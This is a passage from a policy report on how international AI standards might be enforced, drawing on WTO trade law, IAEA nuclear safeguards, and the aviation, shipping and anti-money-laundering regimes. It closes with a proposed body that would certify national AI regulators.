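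Rules about the manufacturer are less certain to count. The Appellate Body has held that a production method must have a "sufficient nexus" to a product's characteristics, but it declined to say exactly how close that connection must be. A requirement to train the software on scans from a wide range of patients might qualify, because the training affects how well the machine works. Requiring the manufacturer to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is more doubtful, because the certificate concerns how the company manages its work.

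When someone in Kenya pays a monthly subscription for a chatbot that runs on servers in the United States, no good crosses the border. The subscription is probably a service, which would put it under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), although WTO members have not settled the question. Under GATS, countries must generally treat foreign suppliers from different members alike. Many other GATS duties, including equal treatment of foreign and domestic suppliers, apply only in sectors a country has agreed to open, and only on the terms it has listed.

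GATS has no equivalent of Article 2.4. In sectors that a country has opened, judges assessing certain licensing and technical requirements must take account of international standards, but only those the country itself applies. This provision therefore puts little pressure on a government that has never applied the international AI standard. Governments must report significant new laws in those sectors at least once a year but, unlike under the TBT Agreement, they do not have to circulate drafts for comment.

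People mostly use frontier models as online services, so trade law would support an international standard for these models much less than one for medical devices. The same model could fall under the agreement on goods when it is part of an imported machine and the agreement on services when it is sold as a subscription.

### Which AI rules have reached the WTO?

Governments have notified AI measures to the TBT Committee even though the question about goods and services is unsettled. The EU notified its draft AI Act in November 2021, although the Act covers AI sold on its own as well as AI inside physical products. Kenya has notified a code of practice for AI applications. Da Fonseca Azevedo estimates that by July 2024 members had notified about 500 measures on digital products, including AI, other software, drones, self-driving vehicles and connected devices. She sorted the notifications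 by hand from 3,676 search results, so the total is approximate.

She also counted 51 trade concerns about such products. Lachmann (2025), in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?*, used somewhat different criteria and found 47 up to summer 2025, more than half of them raised since 2020. Every one of the 47 except a Korean complaint about a Russian vehicle rule involved China, the EU or the United States. Four members raised most of them, sometimes jointly:

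| WTO member | Digital concerns it raised | Digital concerns about its own rules |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25 | 3 |
| China | 21 | 19 |
| European Union | 18 | 16 |
| Japan | 17 | 0 |

The American figure in the last column is probably low because the United States has few comprehensive digital rules, and the agreement constrains only countries that regulate.

China's challenge to the EU AI Act is the clearest AI case so far. In March 2022, China told the committee that the draft defined AI systems too broadly and asked the EU to drop a rule giving market authorities access to source code. The EU replied that its definition drew on one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and that authorities would have to give reasons before seeing any code. China later questioned the Act's penalties and its procedures for assessing compliance. Lachmann finds that the final definition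 was still broad and that the EU's replies clarified the law but did not adopt China's suggestions.

Other concerns have produced even less discussion. Members raised China's cybersecurity and encryption laws more than 25 times each between 2017 and November 2025, but often repeated earlier statements. Repeating a concern still keeps some pressure on a government to justify its rules. Business and Maritime West Africa reports that the committee also held eight thematic sessions in 2025 for broader discussion of subjects including AI, semiconductors and medical devices.

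WTO members now seldom argue that digital rules fall outside the TBT Agreement. South Korea once said that its standard for a wireless internet platform belonged under GATS, and China made a similar objection about data transfers, but Lachmann finds no recent examples. The EU answered China's questions about the AI Act without contesting the TBT Committee's role. This suggests that governments are comfortable discussing AI in the committee, but it is weak evidence that the agreement legally covers AI, because a government can notify a measure as a courtesy without accepting that it has to. By the end of 2025 no digital trade concern had become a formal dispute, so no WTO panel had ruled on whether an AI law like the EU's is a technical regulation.

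## What could an AI body take from the International Atomic Energy Agency?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and these inspections are mostly about weapons. It also publishes standards for running nuclear plants safely, which in practice are mostly advice to states. Proposals for "an IAEA for AI" tend to merge these two jobs and describe inspectors enforcing safety standards around the world.

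### Safety standards

The IAEA's Statute, the treaty that created the agency in 1957, lets it adopt safety standards. The agency must apply them to its own operations and to projects it assists. Elsewhere it can apply them only if the states concerned ask. The IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* likewise lets states decide whether to adopt its principles for activities the agency does not assist. According to ONR's *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*, a page from Britain's nuclear regulator, the agency has published more than 200 standards, none of them binding on states. The regulator used them as a benchmark when it reviewed its own principles.

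When governments wanted firm duties on nuclear safety, they wrote separate treaties. Tonhauser (2009) counts 14 multilateral agreements and two codes of conduct that states adopted under the agency's auspices. One of the agreements, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, obliges a state to warn others about an accident that could spread radiation across borders. Governments adopted it in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster.

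A similar treaty for AI would make the incident-sharing proposed in the September 2026 call a legal duty, and it would need no inspectors or trade penalties. This is probably the easiest part of the nuclear system to copy. It would work less well for AI, though, because a government usually learns of a reactor accident quickly, while an AI developer could know about a serious incident for weeks before telling anyone.

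### How inspections become binding

Joining the IAEA does not oblige a country to accept inspections. *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, 2013) explains that the country has to consent to them, usually by signing a separate agreement with the agency. The agency calls the accounting and inspection measures in these agreements "safeguards". Countries outside the IAEA can sign these agreements too.

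The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, obliges most countries to sign a safeguards agreement with the agency. Article III.1 requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. These safeguards are meant only to verify that the material does not end up in nuclear explosives. They do not cover whether a reactor is well maintained, and the NPT allows some military uses of nuclear material, such as powering submarines.

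An AI treaty could copy this structure. Almost every state might join an organisation that places few obligations on its members, and a smaller number could then accept inspections under a second treaty. The weakness is that the countries that most need inspecting could join the organisation but not the second treaty, just as India, Israel and Pakistan belong to the IAEA but have not joined the NPT.

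### From a declaration to the Security Council

Under safeguards, a state first declares all its nuclear material and facilities, including facilities that are empty or under construction, along with the facilities' designs. Inspectors then check that the declaration is correct and complete.

After that, the work resembles auditing a warehouse. For each facility, inspectors compare the records with what they can measure:

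material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships out 30 kg and has 109 kg at the end. It should have 110 kg, so 1 kg is unaccounted for. The cause could be theft, residue in the pipes or an inaccurate scale. Inspectors take samples to check the measurements, and they use seals and cameras to detect anyone moving material between visits.

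The agency judges how much a discrepancy matters by comparing it with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. At big plants, measurement error alone can exceed these amounts. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. This is one reason the agency needs cameras and seals as well as measurements.

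Accounting cannot detect material that a state never declared. The Additional Protocol, a further agreement that states can choose to sign, is meant to close this gap. The IAEA's Board approved its model text in 1997. The Protocol gives inspectors short-notice access to every building on a nuclear site and the right to take environmental samples outside declared locations. It also gives them information about uranium mines, research and equipment manufacturing.

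Inspectors report any breach they find to the agency's Director General, who passes the report to the 35-member Board of Governors. Under Article XII.C of the Statute, the Board calls on the state to correct any non-compliance it finds and "shall report" it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) counted six cases of non-compliance up to that year.

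The IAEA's own penalties are mild. It can cut off nuclear assistance, ask for the return of materials and suspend a persistent violator's membership rights. Only the Security Council can order all UN members to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. For this reason, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which proposed the International AI Organization (IAIO), gives the IAEA only partial credit for enforcement.

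### Trade as a reason to accept inspection

Trade plays a larger role in the nuclear system before a violation than after one. Article III.2 of the NPT bars parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material involved. Supplier countries often insisted on inspections even before the NPT, and Rockwood finds that most of the states with older, narrower safeguards agreements had requested those agreements for this reason. The IAEA does not verify that exporters follow Article III.2, so enforcement depends on the exporting governments.

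The treaty rule covers the traded material, and for years many suppliers did not ask whether the buyer accepted inspections of everything else. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group of exporting governments, agreed to sell reactors, fuel and other specialised items only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. It exempted the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises. The group decides by consensus, and its guidelines are not legally binding.

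In September 2008, after the United States lobbied hard for it, the group exempted India from the 1992 condition. India had never joined the NPT and had kept its weapons programme, so it could not meet the condition. Suppliers had formed the group in response to India's first nuclear test, in 1974, which used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In return for the exemption, India promised to put more of its civilian reactors under safeguards, sign an Additional Protocol and continue its moratorium on tests. Its weapons programme and several reactors stayed outside the inspections.

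The ban had given India a reason to accept more inspections, so making supply conditional had some effect. But India got the trade without meeting the full condition, because the most influential supplier wanted closer relations with India. An AI body would face the same danger if a country that made advanced chips wanted to sell them to an uncertified ally.

A more recent deal, between the United States and Saudi Arabia, raises similar doubts. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reports that the proposed agreement would allow inspections at as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites. The Additional Protocol was written to address the problem of secret sites.

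### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq's case showed the weakness of checking only what a state declares. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly checked its declared material without finding that any had been diverted. After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much broader powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site they had been visiting for years. The inspectors then dismantled the programme, which they could do only because Iraq had lost the war.

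North Korea declared a small amount of plutonium in 1992, and within months the agency's samples suggested that it had produced more. North Korea refused inspectors access to two suspected waste sites, and the Board reported it to the Security Council in April 1993. The Council urged North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production for eight years and then collapsed. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, and the Council imposed sanctions only after the country tested a bomb in 2006. The Board was still discussing the case in September 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6* (2026). The Jerusalem Post reports that North Korea is expanding its uranium enrichment.

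Iran's case has lasted more than 20 years. The Board first reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006 for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed a series of sanctions when Iran refused. A 2015 deal suspended the sanctions, and they returned in 2025.

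The agency had spent years asking Iran to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites when its Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States later joined. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since.

The Board took 15 months to send its finding to the Security Council, despite the word "shall" in the Statute. It did so on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), new sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them. Both countries opposed the 2026 referral, although they had voted for the one in 2006. They also reject the legitimacy of the UN committee that oversees the existing sanctions, and this has effectively blocked the committee's work, according to Kossaify's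 *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026).

The agency has lost track of material that it had measured precisely. Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, this contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of such material. Yet in November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board that inspectors had lacked "continuity of knowledge" about the stockpile for a year and a half (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*). In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant, which the strikes did not damage.

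The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran disclosed just before the bombing, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026). Iran says talks on inspections cannot go ahead while the United States threatens further attacks.

These cases suggest that inspectors can catch a determined state, especially when they can take samples and look beyond declared sites. The record on enforcement is much less encouraging. The Security Council did little about North Korea until the country had a bomb, and although the Council acted against Iran in 2006, it is unlikely to do so now. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both have vetoes, so an AI body that relied on the Council could do nothing serious against either of them.

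### How well does the comparison fit AI?

Nuclear accounting works because plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to make and impossible to copy. An inventory can reveal the theft of 10 kg of plutonium because the plant has 10 kg less, but it would not reveal that someone had copied an AI model's parameters, because the developer would still have the original. Trager and colleagues also point out that running a trained model takes far less computing power than creating one, so many more countries and firms could use a stolen model than could have built it.

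AI also has no equivalent of the 25 kg figure. The usual substitute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. The proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* set thresholds for oversight from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The right figure also keeps falling as developers find more efficient ways to train. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance drops about tenfold every two years. At that rate, matching the performance of a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train would take only 10²³ FLOP four years later, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends on its design but does not fall that fast.

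Private ownership is a smaller obstacle to inspection than it seems. The IAEA already inspects commercial plants, including those of the uranium enrichment company Urenco, under rules that protect secret centrifuge designs, and its staff must keep industrial secrets. Companies develop most frontier models, and Trager and colleagues would leave contact with them to national regulators because they worry that foreign inspectors could leak secrets. AI firms have more reason to worry about leaks than nuclear firms, since one copied file could hold most of what a competitor wants, but inspectors could check many things without seeing a model's parameters.

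The politics differ more. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals, but both already had nuclear weapons and wanted to stop other countries from getting them, so they drafted the NPT together. The United States and China are still competing to build the most capable AI, and limits on frontier models would constrain them first. Ho and colleagues expect monitoring across such divides to be very difficult, although they think the safety of advanced systems could become a shared interest. The United States and China might, for example, agree to keep models that help make biological weapons away from terrorists. Such an agreement would be closer to the bargain behind the NPT than one to restrain each other would be.

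The NPT also exempts the countries with the most dangerous technology from mandatory safeguards. These are the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, though all five have volunteered some of their facilities. The exemption made the treaty possible, and it was tolerable because the main aim was to stop weapons from spreading to more countries. An AI body that exempted the most advanced states would leave out the companies whose models it most needed to check. Including those companies would require the United States and China to accept more intrusive inspections for AI than they have ever accepted for nuclear material.

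### Could inspectors count chips instead?

The best reply to these objections is that inspectors could count chips instead of models. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, and only a few companies can make the chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* quotes a description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that inspectors can find it, suppliers can withhold it, and both can measure it. Trager and colleagues suggest exploring a registry of chip owners, with a unique ID for each chip. States could then declare their large data centres, and inspectors could check the chips against the registry, much as IAEA inspectors check nuclear material against a plant's records.

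To find a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days, they would be looking for about 3,200 Nvidia H100s, which were leading AI chips in 2023. This rough estimate assumes that each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that the run achieves 40 per cent of that. That many chips would make a large and visible installation. If training became ten times more efficient, 320 chips would produce a similar model, and a government could hide those in an ordinary office building. Counting chips would therefore work best for the largest training runs. It also would not show whether the chips were training a model or serving customers, or where a finished model had gone.

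Even so, an AI body could apply its own version of Article III.2 to chips, allowing countries to buy them only if they declared their data centres and let inspectors in. The American, Japanese and Dutch export controls that Ho and colleagues describe show that supplier governments can restrict this trade. But those controls were designed to keep certain chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and did not offer it access in return for inspections. A nuclear-style bargain would have to make that offer. The United States would also have to accept inspections of its own data centres if the rules were to cover the most advanced models.

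## How do the aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering bodies hold states to their standards?

Trager and colleagues model their International AI Organization on three existing bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) are UN specialised agencies that set rules for aircraft and ships. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which is not based on a treaty, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. All three rely on others for enforcement, with national regulators grounding aircraft, port inspectors detaining ships and banks blocking payments. This arrangement is the closest existing equivalent to international standards enforced through trade.

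### Aviation

ICAO's founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, has 193 parties. The treaty's 19 annexes contain technical rules on matters such as pilots' licences, maintenance and airport design. The ICAO Council, made up of 36 elected states, adopts an annex or an amendment by a two-thirds vote. The new text takes effect without ratification by states after three months, or longer if the Council chooses, unless a majority of all member states register disapproval.

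A state can still opt out of most standards. Under Article 38, a government that finds it impracticable to follow a standard must immediately notify ICAO how its own practice differs. The Convention sets no penalty for this. However, Article 33 obliges countries to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences only if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. If a country falls below the minimum, others may refuse to accept its airlines' certificates and licences, though they can still choose to let the airlines in.

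ICAO has carried out compulsory safety audits since 1999. Its auditors examine the national aviation authority, not individual airlines. They score the country on whether it has adequate laws, enough qualified inspectors and a working system for licensing airlines. If they find an immediate danger that the country does not correct in time, ICAO publishes a "significant safety concern", which the industry calls a red flag.

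When a country falls short of ICAO standards, its airlines can lose business in the United States and the EU. Since 1992, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has sorted countries into Category 1, which meet ICAO standards, and Category 2, which do not. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add any, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers. The EU goes further by banning airlines from its airspace. Its list of banned airlines, published since 2006, sometimes includes every airline that a country has certified.

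### Thailand, 2015 to 2025

ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015 and found serious weaknesses in how its Department of Civil Aviation certified airlines. In March, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and carriers such as NokScoot and Thai AirAsia X had to cancel planned services. ICAO raised the red flag on 18 June, after Thailand failed to fix the problem in time. The FAA moved Thailand to Category 2 on 1 December. The EU reviewed the case that month and decided against a ban.

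Thailand's government replaced the department with a new authority in October 2015, brought in foreign experts and began to recertify every airline that flew abroad. On 1 September 2017, the new authority suspended the international flights of 12 airlines that had not finished the process. ICAO lifted the red flag on 6 October. The FAA did not restore Category 1 until 22 April 2025, more than nine years after the downgrade.

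The penalties hurt Thai airlines much more than they hurt Thailand. Foreign airlines could still fly to Bangkok, and the number of foreign visitors rose from 24.8 million in 2014 to 29.9 million in 2015. The American downgrade had little immediate effect, because Thai Airways had ended its Los Angeles route in October 2015 and no other Thai airline flew to the United States. The earlier Japanese and Korean restrictions closed markets into which Thai budget airlines were expanding. Thailand had a large tourist industry to protect and the money to rebuild its regulator, so its recovery is weak evidence of how a poorer country would respond.

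Nepal has had a harder time. The EU banned all its airlines in December 2013. ICAO withdrew its safety concern in 2017, but the EU ban was still in place eight years later. In both cases, regulators in a large market kept their penalty long after ICAO was satisfied. The FAA and the EU make their own assessments, and neither has to follow ICAO's timetable.

### Shipping

The IMO's member states agree on shipping standards in treaties. The most important for safety is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). The country whose flag a ship flies is responsible for inspecting and certifying it.

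These treaties need frequent technical changes, which the IMO once struggled to make. Under the 1960 version of SOLAS, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. Governments adopted several sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none ever received enough acceptances. When they rewrote the treaty in 1974, they introduced tacit acceptance, under which new technical rules bind every party that does not object by a set date.

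Under SOLAS, the parties at an IMO committee first adopt an amendment by a two-thirds vote. They then have a fixed period to object, normally two years and never less than one, and a government that does nothing counts as having agreed. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for everyone except the objectors. In a treaty with 150 parties, 51 would have to object to block an amendment by number alone. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the IMO used this procedure to bring in a new security code for ships and ports in under 19 months, from December 2002 to July 2004.

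Tacit acceptance does not make a state join the treaty, and SOLAS still requires explicit acceptance for changes to its articles and general provisions. States also have to adopt an amendment before the period for objections begins, and the fight since 2025 over carbon rules for shipping has shown that adoption can be the hardest part.

Most enforcement happens in port. In 1982, European maritime authorities began to coordinate their inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), which is an agreement between authorities and not a treaty. It now also includes Canada. An inspector who boards a ship checks its certificates and general condition, and looks more closely if something seems wrong. If the ship is unsafe, the inspector can detain it until the owner makes repairs. The owner pays for the repairs and loses income every day the ship is idle. If the authorities detain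 a ship repeatedly, they can ban it from every port in the region.

*Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern*, published by IIMS, a professional body for marine surveyors, reports that Paris MoU authorities carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025. They found deficiencies in 9,879 of them, or 60 per cent, but detained only 688 ships and banned 19. The detention rate was 4.18 per cent, up from 4.03 per cent in 2024. The Tokyo MOU is a parallel agreement for the Asia-Pacific region. Its *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* records 35,546 inspections that year, the most in its history, and a falling detention rate.

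Inspectors also rate flag states. The Paris MoU (2026) puts each flag with at least 30 inspections over three years on a white, grey or black list, according to how often authorities detained its ships. A bad record raises the risk rating of every ship under that flag. Inspectors aim to inspect high-risk ships every five or six months but may not inspect low-risk ships for two years or more, so shipowners have a financial reason to prefer a flag with a good record.

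A shipowner also gains little by registering in a country that has not joined SOLAS. Parties to the treaty must give the ships of non-parties "no more favourable treatment" than their own, so an inspector in Rotterdam applies the same safety requirements to a ship whatever its flag state has ratified. The non-party takes on no legal duty, but its ships must comply to use the port.

This system grew up partly because many flag states did their job badly. Shipowners can register ships in countries they have no real connection to, known as flags of convenience, and some registries compete on low fees and light supervision. Others, including Liberia and the Marshall Islands, have long had good inspection records, so open registration does not by itself make ships unsafe. A bigger weakness is that port inspectors can check only ships that call at their ports. Since 2022, hundreds of ageing tankers,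 some under false flags, have carried Russian oil to buyers in Asia while mostly avoiding European ports.

### Money laundering: standards without a treaty

Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) describe the two parts of FATF's framework. Its 40 recommendations cover subjects such as checking customers' identities, reporting suspicious transactions and finding out who really owns a company. Its 11 "Immediate Outcomes" measure how well a country's system works in practice. A country can score well on the recommendations and badly on the outcomes if, for example, it requires banks to report suspicious transactions but nobody investigates the reports.

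More than 200 countries and territories have committed to following the FATF recommendations, though no state ratifies them. Most made this commitment through regional bodies, because FATF itself has only about 40 members. Each government then writes the requirements into its own law.

FATF evaluates countries by peer review. A team of about five experts visits the country for around ten working days, according to *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study for the Inter-American Development Bank (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026). At least 27 weeks later, FATF's members discuss the team's report at a plenary meeting and have the final say over the report's wording. A country with poor results normally has a year to improve before FATF decides whether to list it.

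FATF publishes two lists three times a year. According to FATF's *grey list* (2026), the countries on it have "committed to resolve swiftly the identified strategic deficiencies" under increased monitoring. The blacklist is for countries that pose a high risk and have not done enough to fix it. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that on 30 October FATF took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list. The blacklist still consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only to require closer checks on business with Myanmar.

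National authorities pass these decisions on to banks. The US Treasury's financial crime agency told American institutions to consider the October changes when they reviewed their own policies, and in Britain HM Treasury published its *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) for the same purpose. FATF does not ask for extra checks on customers from grey-listed countries, but a bank that handles dirty money can face a very large fine, so it may ask those customers for more documents, charge them more or stop serving them. Lagarda and Verastegui note that many banks build country ratings into automated systems and update those ratings when FATF publishes its lists. Morse (2019) argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that this pressure from banks and investors drives governments to change their policies.

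### How much does grey-listing cost a country?

The best-known estimate comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021). They studied quarterly flows of foreign capital into 89 mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. Missing data reduced the sample for their main estimate to 81 countries, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed.

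Countries with weak institutions are more likely to end up on the list, and investors may avoid them anyway. A fair comparison therefore has to control for other influences on investment, such as credit ratings, exchange rates and American interest rates. With all their variations and combinations, Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 possible control variables, far too many for an ordinary regression. They used a machine-learning method called lasso to choose among them. An ordinary regression picks the coefficients β that make the squared prediction errors as small as possible. Lasso adds a penalty for large coefficients:

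minimise (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ′β)² + λ Σ |βⱼ|

Here y is the outcome, x is the set of controls, and λ sets the size of the penalty. As λ grows, the coefficients of weak predictors shrink to zero, which removes those predictors from the model. Kida and Paetzold ran lasso once to find the controls that predict capital inflows and again to find those that predict grey-listing. They then ran an ordinary regression on grey-listing and every control selected in either round. Using both rounds makes it less likely that they left out a control that affects both grey-listing and capital inflows.

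Grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an estimated 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.6 to 10.5 per cent. A country that produces $40 billion a year, or about $10 billion a quarter, would receive roughly $760 million less in a quarter.

The estimate is an average over the period from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after it. When Kida and Paetzold narrowed this to one quarter on each side, the loss fell to 4.8 per cent. Less than 1 per cent of their observations involved a grey-listing, so a few unusual cases could strongly affect the result. A simpler analysis in the same paper found that inflows rebounded after the initial fall, and that residents of listed countries sent less money abroad, which offset part of the loss.

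Lagarda and Verastegui find an effect in the same direction but much smaller. They used similar methods on 86 countries, 45 of them grey-listed, with data up to 2024. Inflows of capital and bank money fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. To separate the effect of the listing from that of bad news leaking out during an evaluation, they also compared flows just before and just after publication, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Capital inflows fell by about 2.5 per cent of quarterly GDP in developing economies and 1.2 per cent in advanced ones. After FATF removed a country from the list, it regained only 40 to 70 per cent of what it had lost, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have cut.

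Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don’t work the way you think they do*, doubt that listing has any general effect on financial flows. Morse had found that it cuts cross-border bank lending by about 15 per cent, but they noticed that gaps in the data had left only ten of the 47 listed countries in the analysis. When they included all 47, in the version published in 2024, the estimated fall shrank to less than 3 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. They also found no consistent harm to foreign direct investment, portfolio inflows or World Bank aid. Banks, they argue, consult many competing lists and buy detailed reports on individual clients, so a FATF listing adds little to what they know. On this view, governments comply because they believe that the list will hurt them.

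The larger sample is an improvement, but including all 47 countries meant leaving out the control variables. When Case-Ruchala and Nance filled in the missing data with estimates instead, they still found no effect. However, Kida and Paetzold cite a 2016 study by Collin, Cook and Soramaki, which used data from the interbank messaging network SWIFT and found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments. Together, the studies suggest that grey-listing usually does some financial damage, probably closer to the 2026 estimate than to the IMF paper's. Fear of a larger loss may still persuade governments to act, though that fear could fade if enough of them were listed without much harm.

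### Paper compliance and political listing

FATF's threat to list countries has changed laws more than behaviour. FATF reported in 2022 that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily adopted its 40 recommendations, up from 36 per cent a decade earlier, but that many still did poorly on effectiveness. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested compliance by emailing thousands of firms that set up companies, posing as customers who wanted anonymous shell companies. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification. Firms in rich countries did worse than firms in well-known tax havens.

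Listing can be especially hard on poor countries, which have few specialists to draft laws or prepare for an evaluation. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reports that donors such as the World Bank often treat a whole grey-listed country as high-risk and slow or stop payments, which affects charities that have nothing to do with money laundering. In October 2024, FATF accepted part of this criticism and decided to focus on richer countries and those with large financial sectors, and to give the least developed countries two years instead of one to improve.

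Critics also accuse FATF of listing countries for political reasons. In 2021, India's foreign minister told party colleagues that Pakistan was on the grey list because of India's efforts. Powerful countries seem less likely to be listed. In its 2016 evaluation, the United States received the lowest possible rating for its rules on identifying the true owners of companies, one of FATF's central requirements, but was never listed. Influential allies don't always protect a country, though, since FATF has listed Turkey, a NATO member, and the United Arab Emirates, a close American partner. Azinge-Egbiri, Malala and Masciandaro (2024), in *Do Things Fall Apart?*, note that there is little research on the politics and biases of listing, which makes it hard to tell how common such cases are.

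### Why the penalties work, and on whom

| | ICAO | IMO | FATF |
|---|---|---|---|
| International legal duty | Treaty, but states can notify differences | Treaty, updated by tacit acceptance | None |
| Who checks | ICAO auditors, then US and EU regulators | Port inspectors | Experts from other countries |
| What a violator can lose | Routes and landing rights | Time in port, or access to it | Bank services and foreign capital |
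| Who imposes the loss | Destination countries | Port states | Banks and investors |

Each system relies on a point that businesses cannot avoid. Aircraft have to land, ships have to dock, and large international payments usually have to pass through a bank that wants to keep its access to dollars. The authorities that control these points can act without the violator's consent or a UN vote.

The penalty also depends on a few large markets. Most airlines would lose little if Nepal refused them entry, but a refusal by the EU would shut them out of much of Europe. This makes coordination easier, because a handful of governments can enforce a standard worldwide. The same dependence explains why Russian oil could keep moving by sea once enough buyers outside Europe were willing to take it.

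Countries have the strongest common interest in aviation safety. An unsafe airliner endangers its own passengers and the country it flies over, and a crash hurts the whole industry. The common interest is weaker in shipping, because an owner who saves money on maintenance can leave others to pay for an oil spill. It is weakest in money laundering, because some countries and banks earn money from hosting suspicious funds. That may be why so much compliance with FATF's standards exists only on paper.

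All three systems are much better at disciplining small countries than countries that control the main markets. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, and regulators elsewhere relied heavily on its work. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, and American investigators later found that the FAA had left too much of the safety assessment to Boeing. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the EU followed a day later. The United States, Boeing's home and one of its largest markets, was among the last to act, and no country downgraded the FAA in response. The United States would also be both the home of many frontier models and one of their largest markets.

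## How would certifying whole countries work for AI?

The International AI Organization (IAIO), which Trager and colleagues proposed in August 2023, is the most detailed design for a trade-enforced AI body. It would certify jurisdictions, meaning territories with their own laws and regulators, and leave national authorities to oversee companies and models. A country would earn its certificate by writing the IAIO's minimum standards into law and showing that its regulators could enforce them. Certified countries would restrict AI trade with uncertified ones.

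The design covers only civilian AI, meaning all AI except systems that states build under their direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. Trager and colleagues chose this focus because companies lead AI development and arms control is slow. The exclusion makes agreement easier, but a government could remove a frontier project from the IAIO's oversight by taking it over.

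The import rule is worded in two ways. One allows a member to admit an AI product only if every jurisdiction in its supply chain is certified. The other requires certification of the place where developers trained the AI. Both cover much more than foreign chatbots. A member might have to turn away a car because its designers used a model from an uncertified country, which a customs officer could not tell by inspecting the car. Trager and colleagues accept that global supply chains can make AI products "nearly inscrutable" unless regulators can rely on one another's standards.

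Members could also refuse to export chips, models and other inputs to uncertified countries. They could borrow the "no undercut" policy of existing export-control groups, which makes it harder for a buyer to shop around for a willing seller. But a certificate would not guarantee supply. The United States could still withhold advanced chips from China even if China were certified, and that possibility would give China less reason to seek a certificate.

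### Making enforcement a condition of certification

In the basic version of the design, each member decides whether to restrict trade. In the "strong" version, a country must put the restrictions into its own law before it can get a certificate (Harack 2024, *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*).

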